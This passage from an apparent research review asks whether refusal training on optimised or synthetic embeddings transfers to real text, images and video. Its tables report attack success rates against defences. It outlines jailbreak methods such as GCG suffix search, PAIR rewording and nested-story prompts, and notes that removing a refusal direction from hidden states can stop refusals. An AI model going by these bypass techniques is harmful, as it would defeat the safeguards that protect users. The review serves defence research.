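Soft prompts for language models are a closer comparison, because researchers optimise the input embeddings directly. A soft prompt (or continuous prompt) is a set of free vectors placed before a text and tuned until a frozen model performs a task well. The obvious way to interpret one is to replace each vector with the nearest word in the vocabulary.

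Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that this interpretation can be completely wrong. They trained prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and minimised

task loss + γ · (distance to the embeddings of a chosen text).

The 62 chosen texts, 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences, had nothing to do with the task. With γ = 0.01, the words nearest to the prompt usually overlapped with the chosen text by 94% or more, and accuracy fell by no more than about 2% compared with unrestricted prompts. On the film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. The exception was TREC, a set of questions to sort by type of answer, with an overlap of 86% and a drop of 2.3%. The effect was stronger in larger models and weaker for prompts of only four tokens, where the overlap stayed below 60%.

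So a vector's position is weak evidence of what it makes a model do. This weakens one argument for transfer and one against it, because SEA's embeddings could have the same effect as a photograph of a bomb while lying far from all such photographs, or a different effect while lying close to them.

Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, found that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language, so comparing them directly with words may be misleading. In an example from the project page *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, the nearest words to a prompt that makes a model concise include "London" and a Bengali word for "of individuals", all with a cosine similarity of only about 0.09. *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization*, from the same project, reports that training the vectors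 in context keeps the model's activations within the range of natural language, and that the model can then describe what the prompt does. Optimising SEA's embeddings under a wider variety of questions might have a similar effect, though nobody has shown this.

A model may also fail to explain what a vector means when asked. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), researchers tuned soft tokens to help a vision-language model find objects in pictures, then asked the model to describe the tokens. It usually named the closest text token, which was the blank space the tuning had started from. A longer procedure turned the tokens into a useful written prompt with a detection score of 12.5, but the same procedure scored 12.2 without the soft tokens.

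Those tokens had a function the model couldn't describe. SEA instead optimises vectors to elicit a description, so the model may describe a bomb without activating the features that refusal depends on. SEA's check with reworded questions can't detect this, because it tests only descriptions.

### Refusal directions from text, applied to images and video

The best evidence for shared features comes from refusal directions. To find one, researchers average a model's hidden states over harmful requests that it refuses, subtract the average over harmless requests that it answers, and scale the difference to length 1. Moving a hidden state along this direction makes the model more likely to refuse, and removing the direction from the hidden state can stop it from refusing.

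D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, computed such directions from text alone and applied them to pictures. Writing h for the hidden state and d for the direction, they first tried

h + α · (h · d) · d,

which strengthens whatever tendency towards refusal or acceptance is already there. They asked Qwen3-VL, Gemma3 and InternVL 3.5 to caption safe and unsafe pictures, so any harm was in the picture. At most layers the models refused more of the unsafe ones. A direction learned from written requests therefore carries information about harm in images.

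In the same test, the hidden states for both safe and unsafe pictures pointed strongly towards refusal. At one layer of Gemma3, steering made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe pictures. D'Incà and colleagues attributed this to a component that images in general share, which they estimated by averaging the hidden states for randomly coloured images. After they subtracted this average, the hidden states for safe pictures moved towards acceptance and those for unsafe pictures moved towards refusal.

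The coloured images serve the same purpose here as the synthetic cake in the linear example. They contain the irrelevant component without the harmful content, which makes it possible to remove that component and keep the harmful content.

The final method, MARS, needs no training and steers only when the corrected state points towards refusal. It acts at a layer chosen with text data and the coloured images, and only for the first word piece of the answer. It moves the state by the distance to the nearer of the two text averages. The table gives refusal rates in percent. The video test combines harmful clips with innocent-looking requests.

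| Model | Safe images, before → MARS | Unsafe images, before → MARS | Harmful video, before → MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 4B | 0.1 → 1.3 | 18.2 → 43.3 | – |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 → 7.3 | 0.2 → 68.1 | 28.8 → 69.2 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5 → 10.3 | 11.2 → 70.4 | 4.7 → 11.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 → 2.2 | 14.2 → 78.5 | 28.8 → 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 → 0.6 | 22.9 → 51.1 | 26.2 → 78.2 |

The difference in refusal rates between safe and unsafe images matters most here, since pushing every input towards refusal would raise both rates. The difference is large in all five models, but it depends heavily on the correction. Without the correction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images and InternVL refused 63.9%.

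Some results are much weaker. InternVL still answered nearly nine in ten of the harmful video requests, although it had refused most of the unsafe images. Qwen3.5 fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures. D'Incà and colleagues attribute this drop to modest over-refusal, but the model refused only 0.6% of the safe images, so its behaviour on captions did not reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere.

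An answer also counted as a refusal if it matched a stock phrase such as "I am sorry". On HADES, a set of jailbreak images with harmful instructions, InternVL's refusal rate rose to 88.3%, but a separate judge rated only 79.8% of its answers safe. At least 8.5% of the answers therefore contained a refusal phrase but were judged unsafe.

MARS indirectly supports transfer. If text, images and video lead to refusal along a common direction, training that strengthens refusal along that direction with one kind of input should help with the others. Training on optimised embeddings would transfer this way only if the embeddings also activate the direction, which D'Incà and colleagues had no reason to test.

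Han, Choi and Takahashi (2026), in *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?*, looked for the parts of a model where removing a refusal direction has an effect. In a Llama-based vision model, removal inside the language model raised the attack success rate on HADES from 3.4% to 61.6%. Removal at the projector, using a direction computed from images, left the rate at 2.1%. HADES puts harmful text beside its pictures, and the attacks worked because of the text, so these results are weak evidence about harm in images. The differences were smaller on VLGuard, where removal raised the rate by 12 points inside the language model, 2 at the projector and 3.5 at the encoder.

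This is mildly encouraging for SEA. Its embeddings skip the encoder but pass through the language model, where refusal seems easiest to influence. The encoder may still matter, because a stronger intervention on it raised the attack success rate on VLGuard from 3.5% to 23.2%.

### How adding a picture weakens refusal

A model that refuses a harmful written request may answer it when a picture is attached, which suggests that text and images don't share all the features relevant to refusal. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,110 harmful requests from VLSafe, a dataset whose pictures are harmless and unnecessary for the answer. The model gave unsafe answers to 1.91% of the requests as plain text and 61.53% with the pictures. With a blank image instead, the rate was 56.87%, so the blank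 image produced about 92% of the full increase.

Liu and colleagues then plotted the hidden states at the last layer. Inputs with an image formed a separate cluster from text-only inputs, even if the image was blank or noisy. They took the shift to be the cause of the lost refusals and tried to reverse it. For each request they computed

h(text) − h(text + meaningless image)

and used this difference to move the hidden state for the original picture back towards the text-only states. The unsafe rate fell from 61.53% to 3.15% without any training. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, dropped from 68.0% to 66.1%.

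The damage was smaller on 330 jailbreak prompts that Liu and colleagues paired with related pictures. The unsafe rate was 12.73% for text alone and 21.52% with the pictures, and the correction reduced the rate with pictures to 4.55%. That is below the text-only rate, so the correction must do more than restore the language model's behaviour. It may also push the model towards refusal in general.

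The blank-image result favours SEA. SEA's embeddings all start from a blank image and stay close together, so they probably cause much the same shift. If so, SEA trains refusal in the region of hidden states where it had been failing, and real pictures also produce hidden states in that region. It is less clear that SafeMLLM's vectors, which start from word embeddings, cause this shift.

In VLSafe the harm is in the text. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, compared the same harmful content in text and in pictures. They collected 20,531 images of guns, blood, pornography and similar subjects, generated a caption for each, and asked models to describe the harmful content of either the image or the caption. The table shows the percentage of cases in the gun category where the models avoided a harmful answer.

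| Model | Caption | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 51.94 | 1.95 |
| InstructBLIP | 39.27 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.90 | 5.72 |

No model exceeded 5.72% for pictures in any of the seven categories. The test is rather strict, since models must decline even to describe pictures of alcohol and cigarettes, but the same standard applies to captions.

To explain the gap, Xu and colleagues looked for the layers where refusal begins. They converted each layer's hidden state into word probabilities and found the first layer at which words such as "sorry" gained the most probability. Hiding the harmful words from the model at these layers reduced refusals more than hiding them elsewhere. At the same layers, a picture and its caption had rather dissimilar hidden states, even though their meanings were much closer by CLIP's measure.

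Adding the caption's average hidden state to the picture's states made the models refuse more often, especially at the layers where refusal begins. This evidence is limited because the added states carry the harmful content in text form, and the models may be responding to that. Xu and colleagues also trained a model to bring the two sets of states closer together, without any refusal examples for images. That model avoided harmful answers for 30.83% of the gun pictures, well above the other models but far below the rate for captions.

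These results weaken the inference that a model will refuse two inputs alike if it describes them alike. The models could describe both a photograph of a gun and the sentence "a man holds a gun", but only the sentence reliably led to refusal, even though both are natural inputs. Refusal training on an optimised embedding could likewise fail to transfer to photographs, even if the model describes the embedding correctly. The embedding does have an advantage over text because it enters the model where a picture would.

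### Measuring the similarity directly

None of these studies measures how far optimised embeddings lie from those of real pictures. The raw distance would be a weak guide to transfer anyway, because the prompts that Khashabi and colleagues trained show that a vector's position in embedding space is only loosely related to its function.

The layer-by-layer check from Geirhos and colleagues would be more informative. One would give a model SEA's embeddings of bombs, photographs of bombs and photographs of other things, all with the same question, and compare the hidden states at each layer. The work on MARS suggests first subtracting the average hidden state for harmless inputs of each kind, which again requires harmless optimised embeddings. The most important layers would be those where Xu and colleagues found that refusal begins.

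A more direct test would compute the kernel ratio K(r, e)/K(e, e), where e is an optimised embedding of a bomb and r is a photograph. This takes only one gradient per input. If the ratio were high for photographs of bombs and low for photographs of cakes, training on e should make the model refuse questions about real pictures of bombs but not of cakes. If the ratio were equally high for both, the model would start to refuse questions about cakes as well.

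## What text-only models show about training on vectors no text produces

Several groups have trained text-only language models on optimised vectors and then attacked them with ordinary text, which tests transfer more directly than comparing internal features does.

Text is a hard case because a prompt can only contain vectors from the model's embedding table, and almost any change to one of them gives a vector that matches no token. This kind of training also makes only small changes. Suppose the optimiser can move each vector by up to 10% of the average embedding length L. Two token vectors of that length with cosine similarity c are L√(2 − 2c) apart, so the optimiser can turn one into the other only if c is at least 0.995. Few pairs of tokens are likely to be that similar. The optimiser therefore searches a small region around the original request, which contains almost none of the rewordings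 or suffixes that an attacker could type. The covering argument gives no guarantee here, because it requires the search to include the attacks that are possible with real inputs.

Small changes to the vectors can still decide whether a model complies. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) adjusts a prompt's embeddings while the model is in use, without any training. The method adds random noise to the embeddings, scores the resulting answers with a moderation service, and moves the embeddings in the direction that lowers the score. On five models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, this removed nearly all the answers the service had flagged as harmful, usually within two steps. Yet replacing each optimised vector with its nearest token always gave back the original prompt. The vectors thus had an effect that the nearest text did not, which is a reason to doubt that training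 on such vectors would transfer to text.

### From pseudo-inputs to altered activations

The idea of training on inputs that nobody can supply goes back to at least 2019, when the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger wrote about relaxed adversarial training. They were concerned that a model might fail only on inputs its trainers cannot construct, such as inputs containing the factors of a number that nobody has managed to factor. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary can propose a "pseudo-input", a description of a class of inputs, instead of producing an actual input. Training then penalises the model if it would probably behave badly on an input in that class.

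In 2022, Adam Jermyn proposed letting the adversary change the model's internal activations instead of its inputs, and called this latent adversarial training. Casper and colleagues tested it in 2024 as a defence against failures that developers had not foreseen. Their attack was untargeted, meaning it pushed the model away from the correct output but not towards a particular wrong one.

This early work used unreachable inputs to cover failures that real inputs might miss. SEA uses them mainly because real training files are expensive.

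### Continuous adversarial training

Saving compute was also the reason for using vectors in text models. GCG, a standard attack, adds a nonsense suffix to a harmful request and keeps swapping the suffix's tokens until the model complies. A single attack can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. R2D2, an earlier defence, runs GCG during training, which makes training very slow.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the search over tokens with a search over embeddings. Write E(x) for the embeddings of a harmful request x, r for a refusal and b for a harmful answer. With the model's weights fixed, the attack looks for the change

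δ* = argmax log π(b | E(x) + δ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i.

It takes ten gradient steps. The limit ε is between 5% and 10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. The weights then change to lower

−log π(r | E(x) + δ*) + log π(b | E(x) + δ*) − log π(y | q).

The loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable under attack and the harmful answer less probable. The last term keeps the model useful by training it on ordinary requests q and their answers y. Xhonneux and colleagues call this method CAT. They used the same short refusal for every harmful request and added cut-offs so that training doesn't push the first two terms too far.

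The other method, CAPO, compares the two answers with a frozen copy of the model, much as DPO does, and needs no ordinary requests. The frozen copy receives the unaltered request. Training became unstable when the frozen copy received the attacked version in a DPO setting.

Xhonneux and colleagues used two methods to train five models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on embedding vectors that no text produces. Both methods made the models much more resistant to GCG and to two attacks that produce readable jailbreaks, AutoDAN and PAIR, although none of these attacks appeared in training. This kind of training can therefore transfer to text, at least for harmful requests that remain recognisable in the embeddings.

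### Attacks on the activations

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) combined embedding attacks with attacks inside the model. They added limited perturbations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, only at the positions of the request, and optimised them to make the model give a harmful answer instead of a refusal. A prompt almost surely can't produce states altered in this way, as Mishra and colleagues proved for steering vectors.

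The study includes a control model that had the same kind of refusal training but without perturbations. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three training runs.

| Attack | Untrained | Refusal training | Refusal training with vector attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rewording by another model (PAIR) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
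| Answer already begun for the model | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt (optimised tokens) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for about three quarters of the average reduction, roughly the same share as text-only SFT in the SEA experiments. Adding the vectors still helped against every attack that refusal training had not already stopped. The clearest case is PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewording the request. Refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, but adding the vector attacks reduced the ASR to well below its original level. PAIR's prompts are readable text, very different from perturbed activations, so this result is good evidence of transfer.

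The Llama 3 experiment doesn't show the separate effects of the embedding and activation attacks, because the same model was trained against both. On Llama-2-7B, where Sheshadri and colleagues also tested embedding attacks alone, the combination gave the lowest average attack success rate. The combination took nine times as much computation as refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as much. Sheshadri and colleagues still found working jailbreaks by hand. They warn that their automatic judge sometimes counts failed attacks as successful, so the true success rates may be lower.

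An experiment on backdoors comes closest to the original idea of pseudo-inputs. A backdoored model misbehaves when a prompt contains a secret trigger, which the trainers in this experiment didn't know. Adding latent attacks to DPO made it better at removing the backdoors. The perturbations stood in for the trigger, which the trainers couldn't have written.

### Mixing in real text attacks

These methods date from 2024, and later work found large gaps in the protection they give. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, attacked the trained models in more ways and counted how many requests succeeded with at least one attack. They also proposed a method that combines vectors with real text attacks. If R(x) is a set of rewordings of the request x, the training searches over

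E(x′) + δ, with x′ in R(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

MixAT optimises vectors around reworded requests as well as the original ones. The rewordings come from PAP, which applies a fixed list of persuasion strategies and takes little compute. In each batch, MixAT starts from the rewordings with a fixed probability and otherwise from the original requests.

The table gives the ASR in percent on Zephyr-7B. TAP is a more elaborate version of PAIR. The last column covers all the attacks shown, together with direct requests and AutoDAN.

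| Training | PAP | TAP | PAIR | GCG | Human-written jailbreaks | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 65.0 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 77.5 |
| Vectors around plain requests (CAT) | 25.0 | 27.5 | 55.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 67.5 |
| Reworded text | 2.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| CAT and reworded text, separately | 2.5 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
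| Vectors around reworded text (MixAT) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 0.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Training on vectors and training on reworded text protected against different attacks. Training on reworded text worked well against PAP and TAP, but GCG still succeeded 55% of the time. CAT, which trains on vectors, did much better against GCG and human-written jailbreaks, but more than half of the PAIR attacks still succeeded. MixAT, which combines the two kinds of training, reduced the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded from 67.5% with CAT to 15%. Almost all of this improvement was against attacks that reword the request, since GCG succeeded equally often against MixAT and CAT.

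Training on a narrow set of real attacks can transfer less well than training on vectors, as in the R2D2 row. R2D2, which trains on suffixes that an attacker could type, stopped GCG completely, but 45% of human-written jailbreaks still worked on it, compared with none for CAT. Tong and colleagues found the same with malicious PDF files.

On Llama-3-8B, CAT's training on vectors transferred to one kind of text attack (GCG) but not to another (TAP and PAIR). GCG's attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 7.5%, while TAP's stayed at 47.5% and PAIR's rose slightly, from 67.5% to 70%.

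*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the vector attacks of these methods but gives more weight to the examples on which the model does worst. On Mistral-7B, this reweighting reduced CAT's average ASR over four kinds of attack from 10% to 5.6%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee protection against attacks that differ substantially from those in training.

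Their baselines also show how unreliable the transfer can be. After they retrained Llama-2-7B with CAT, GCG succeeded 32.5% of the time, the same as on the untrained model, whereas CAPO reduced the rate to zero. On Llama-3-8B, retraining with CAT raised GCG's success rate from 10% to 22.5%, although the rate was 2.5% on the publicly released CAT version of that model. Both this study and *MixAT* use only 40 requests, so a single request changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points. The strength of the attack matters too, since GCG succeeded on what appears to be the same untrained Llama 3 model 47.5% of the time in *MixAT* and 10% in this study.

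### A theorem about linear transformers

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) give the first theoretical explanation of why CAT protects against text attacks. They study a simplified transformer with one layer of linear attention. Its prompt contains N examples of a regression problem, each a vector xᵢ with a label yᵢ = w · xᵢ, followed by a new vector whose label the model must predict. The weights w change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples.

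An embedding matrix W turns each input xᵢ, with d₀ numbers, into an embedding Wxᵢ with d numbers. In training, the attack adds a perturbation of length at most ε to each example's embedding. In testing, it changes the inputs themselves, by up to ρ each, but only in the last M examples, which play the part of a jailbreak suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the expected squared error under the test attack is at most

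C · (1 + Mρ²/N²) · (Σσᵢ⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + C′,

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W (the factors by which it stretches different directions), σ_min is the smallest of them, and C and C′ are constants. The bound falls as ε grows, so stronger attacks on the embeddings in training guarantee a lower error under attacks on the inputs.

This guarantee has limits even within the simplified model. If all the singular values equal s, the fraction becomes d / (1 + (ε/s)⁴). It halves when ε = s and falls to about 6% of its original value when ε = 2s. The effect therefore depends on the size of the perturbation relative to W. But training also changes W, and if the singular values grew in proportion to ε, the bound would not fall.

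The constant C′ remains however large ε becomes. This matters because, in Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, the prediction shrinks to zero as ε grows with W fixed, so the model eventually ignores the worked examples. An attacker can't mislead it by changing them, but it can't solve the problem either. A language model that refused every request would be robust in a similar way.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover unreachable vectors

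The proof requires d to be no larger than d₀, so the embedding may not have more dimensions than the input. Suppose also that W has full rank, which is the ordinary case. For any perturbation δ, one can then define

u = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹δ, which gives W(x + u) = Wx + δ.

The input x + u produces the perturbed embedding exactly, so every embedding the model meets in training is reachable.

The covering argument then applies. An input change of length at most ρ moves the embedding by at most σ_max · ρ, where σ_max is the largest singular value. If ε is at least σ_max · ρ, the training search includes every attack used in the test. Fu and Wang's bound also applies to smaller values of ε, but it is still about training on vectors that some input produces.

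The theorem as stated does not assume full rank. With a lower rank, some perturbations have no matching input, but the bound still falls as ε grows. The bound depends only on the total size of the perturbation, though, so it doesn't show whether training in directions no input can reach contributes anything.

Real text meets the theorem's condition on dimensions but not its assumption about which inputs are allowed. Fu and Wang point out that one can write a token as a vector with one position for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's position and zeros elsewhere. The language model in *Corrupted but Correct* would then have d₀ = 152,064 and d = 3,584. A perturbed embedding then has a matching input, but that input is a weighted mixture of many tokens, possibly with negative weights, which nobody can type. The theorem allows such mixtures as inputs, so it doesn't explain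 why training on them helps against actual words.

The theorem's condition on dimensions usually fails for images, because encoders such as LLaVA-1.5's return more numbers than a picture contains. Most perturbations of an image's embedding therefore match no real image. The theorem doesn't directly support SEA or SafeMLLM, but it doesn't count against them either.

### Results on six language models

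Fu and Wang also trained six language models with CAT and tested them against six text attacks. They used 100 harmful requests and tried each attack prompt five times. The table gives the ASR (%) before and after training for four of the attacks. BEAST, like GCG, searches for a suffix, and DeepInception hides the request in a nested story.

| Model | GCG | BEAST | DeepInception | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
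| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 81.8 → 14.4 | 39.8 → 5.8 | 64.4 → 7.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 65.8 → 5.0 | 49.8 → 1.0 | 56.0 → 12.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 18.2 → 17.2 | 30.8 → 8.0 | 24.2 → 13.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 → 3.4 | 20.8 → 4.4 | 37.6 → 0.0 | 41.8 → 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 71.6 → 21.2 | 58.5 → 0.2 | 46.2 → 15.2 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 37.2 → 11.2 | 15.4 → 0.2 | 21.0 → 4.4 |

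Across all six attacks, the ASR fell in 35 of 36 comparisons. The exception was a suffix attack called GCQ on Llama-2-7B, where the ASR rose from 5.6% to 8.0%. In experiments by Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, retraining Llama 2 with CAT lowered the average ASR only from 11.25% to 10.63%, so the weak result on GCQ may not be due to chance.

This is broad evidence that the whole training procedure works on text, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the vectors, because the experiments include no model trained on the same refusals without perturbations. The quality of ordinary answers also fell on all six models, so some of the reduction may come from the models becoming less capable. The experiments also don't test the theorem's main prediction, since ε stays at 0.05 throughout. Fu and Wang instead test a variant that evens out the singular values of the embedding matrix, which should help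 according to the bound. Compared with plain CAT, it reduced GCG's success on Llama 2 from 23.6% to 15.6% but raised it on Vicuna from 12.6% to 16.4%.

### An experiment where the vectors didn't help

The main contrary result concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other data that a model reads while working for a user. The model should ignore these instructions and finish the user's task. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried using optimised vectors to train models to do this with little compute.

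Chen and colleagues started from a method that trains Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on fixed text injections. They added ten vectors to each injection at random points, either between sentences or at the end. The vectors began as the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". An optimiser adjusted them for five or ten steps to make the model follow the injection, and DPO then trained the model to prefer the answer to the user's task.

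The table shows the results in percent. The ASR comes from 9,160 test examples, each attacked with six fixed text injections. MMLU-Pro contains difficult exam questions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Position of the vectors | Steps | ASR | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vectors, fixed text only | – | 1.8 | 46.7 | 84.4 |
| Random points | 5 | 7.0 | 45.3 | 82.6 |
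| Random points | 10 | 4.4 | 40.4 | 79.8 |
| Between sentences | 5 | 3.3 | 45.2 | 83.0 |
| Between sentences | 10 | 2.2 | 25.9 | 69.7 |
| End of the injection | 5 | 4.4 | 46.7 | 83.5 |
| End of the injection | 10 | 2.2 | 38.9 | 80.4 |

All six versions did worse than training on the fixed text alone. A longer search lowered the ASR at every position but also damaged the model's general ability. With ten steps and vectors placed between sentences, the MMLU-Pro score fell by almost half. Training on these vectors did change how the model handled ordinary text, but mostly for the worse.

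Chen and colleagues tested one model with 8 billion parameters and one loss, on a task that doesn't involve refusal. Their test was also a poor one for adversarial training, because the fixed injections resemble those in the training data and the baseline already stopped 98% of them. The same baseline failed 89.1% of the time against a genetic search that tried up to 800 injections for each example, but the versions trained with vectors were never tested against that search.

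Another result in the paper shows how much this omission matters. When Chen and colleagues used DPO to train the model on strong injections written by another language model, the ASR on the fixed test was 2.3%, slightly worse than the baseline and about the same as the best versions with vectors. On that test alone, training on real adaptive attacks would also have looked like a failure, but it cut the ASR under the genetic search from 89.1% to 29.2%.

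### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the comparisons. Fu and Wang compare CAT with models without defence training, while Chen and colleagues compare their vectors with a model already trained on text attacks. Llama-3.1-8B without any defence follows the fixed injections 98.1% of the time, so all six versions with vectors would look very successful compared with it. The experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues is more informative than either because it compares refusal training with and without vector attacks, then tests both models against attacks that search for weaknesses. Adding the vector attacks to training helped in those tests.

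The loss may also explain some of the difference. In standard DPO, the frozen copy of the model also receives the attacked input, which Xhonneux and colleagues found unstable with vector attacks. Chen and colleagues avoid this in their SecPO loss by giving the frozen copy the input without the injection, but they tested the vectors only with DPO. Testing the vectors with SecPO would show whether the frozen copy's input was the problem.

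The attacks also differ in form. CAT and latent training make limited changes to the representation of an existing request, while Chen and colleagues insert new vectors and set no limit on how far these can move. SafeMLLM does the same and still works well on images, so inserting vectors can't be the whole explanation. But SafeMLLM's search is longer, with 40 steps at twice the learning rate, and its training includes a separate loss on ordinary questions.

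Refusal may transfer more easily than resistance to injection. A model can refuse a harmful request in much the same way regardless of the surrounding context, and most chat models have already learned to do so. To resist an injection, the model has to ignore one instruction, follow another and still give a correct answer. Training that disturbs how the model reads its input would damage that answer more than it would damage a stock refusal.

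### What carries over to images

Transfer should be easier for images than for text in one respect. A small change to a picture's pixels makes a small change to its embedding, so the embeddings that pictures produce form a continuous set. A perturbation of a picture's embedding can therefore lie partly along directions that other pictures reach, and an attacker could reproduce that part. With text, an attacker can't reproduce any small part of a perturbation, yet training on vectors often transfers.

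But a continuous input also helps the attacker, who can use gradients to adjust the pixels directly instead of testing token substitutions. Some of the low attack success rates on text may reflect how hard it is to search over tokens, so they don't show how well a model would resist optimised images. SafeMLLM's own tests on images are better evidence of that than results from text-only models.

The results from *MixAT* suggest starting the search from varied real inputs, so for images a developer could optimise vectors around the embeddings of photographs, pictures of written requests and images from earlier attacks. Neither SEA nor SafeMLLM does this. Training on text attacks may also help directly, since Chen and colleagues report that their final model, trained only on text injections, resisted injections hidden in images too.

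The text experiments support SafeMLLM more than SEA. In CAT, latent training and MixAT, the harmful request is present in words, and the vectors only make it harder to refuse. SafeMLLM works the same way. SEA replaces the harmful word with a vector that stands for the same thing, and none of these text studies tried that. One could test this in a text-only model by replacing "bomb" in a request with a vector optimised until the model describes it as a bomb, training the model to refuse, and then checking whether it still refuses when the word is put back. The control would be a model trained on the same requests with the word left out.

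## Whether the gain comes from the vectors or from the wording of the prompts

The strongest result in favour of transfer is that SEA outperforms text-only training when tested on real files. But the two models were trained on different prompts as well as different embeddings. SEA's training prompts closely resemble those of the benchmark, and the text-only model's training data contained nothing like them.

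### The prompts side by side

*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the harmful phrase in a request with "this product" or "this activity" and adds a sentence in front that tells the model to look at the picture. Lu and colleagues modelled SEA's training data on this procedure, so its prompts are much like the benchmark's.

| Part of the prompt | SEA (training) | MM-SafetyBench (test) |
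|---|---|---|
| Opening | "The image shows an activity" | "The image shows a phrase of a product." |
| Instruction | "Please comprehend it and respond to the question below." | – |
| Request | "List steps in detail to perform this activity" | "List steps in detail to make this product." |

The SEA request in the table comes from an example Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini of how to rewrite requests. Their video and audio tests use the benchmark's wording too, with "the video" or "the audio" in place of "the image".

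The text-only model trained on the same requests in their original form, with the harmful phrase in place and no mention of an image. Suppose another model had trained on SEA's prompts without SEA's embeddings. Writing A for each model's ASR,

A(text) − A(SEA) = [A(text) − A(prompts)] + [A(prompts) − A(SEA)].

The gain combines the effect of the prompts' wording with the effect of the embeddings. For LLaVA-1.5-7B with SFT, the two effects add up to 11.4 percentage points. Lu and colleagues didn't train the model needed to separate them, so we don't know how much each contributes.

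The wording could lower the ASR even if the embeddings had no effect. Each of SEA's harmful examples introduces an activity or product, asks about it and ends in a refusal. A model could learn to refuse any prompt with this form, which would lead it to refuse almost every picture question in the test. Harmless examples with the same opening but helpful answers would discourage this. Lu and colleagues don't say whether SEA's harmless requests also have that opening.

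Models do learn rules of this kind. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-1.5 after refusal training on VLGuard, where only unsafe questions begin with "share" and most safe ones begin with "what". Changing a question's first word often made the trained model refuse a harmless request or answer a harmful one.

### Why the comparison with VLGuard doesn't settle it

The training sets for SEA and VLGuard differ in their questions and answers as well as their images, though Lu and colleagues call the comparison fair because both methods use SFT and the same number of examples. In one case from their paper, the VLGuard model refuses because the image "falls under the 'Risky Behavior' category", while the SEA model refuses in the style of Llama 2, saying that it is just an AI assistant. Any of these differences could explain SEA's lower ASR, including the match between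 its prompts and the test.

The generated files came from SEA's requests, and Lu and colleagues probably used the same prompts with them. If so, the tie between SEA and generated images under SFT could mean that synthetic embeddings work as well as pictures, or that most of the gain comes from the shared wording and what fills the image's position hardly matters.

### A low ASR without recognition

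A model can have a low ASR without refusing, because it misreads the picture or only describes it, so Liu and colleagues also report a refusal rate. Lu and colleagues report only the ASR.

In an extreme example from *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with a text-only unlearning method, which teaches a model not to give harmful answers. The trained model was safe on at least 95% of the items in each of three benchmarks, but it scored zero on MME, a test of perception and reasoning with pictures, because it had begun to repeat itself.

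A refusal rate would expose that model, but it wouldn't expose one that refuses everything, since every item in the benchmark counts as harmful. Let r(harmful) be the refusal rate for harmful pictures and r(harmless) the rate for harmless pictures with the same prompts. Recognition shows up in the difference,

r(harmful) − r(harmless).

A model that refuses every question about a picture has an ASR of zero and a difference of zero.

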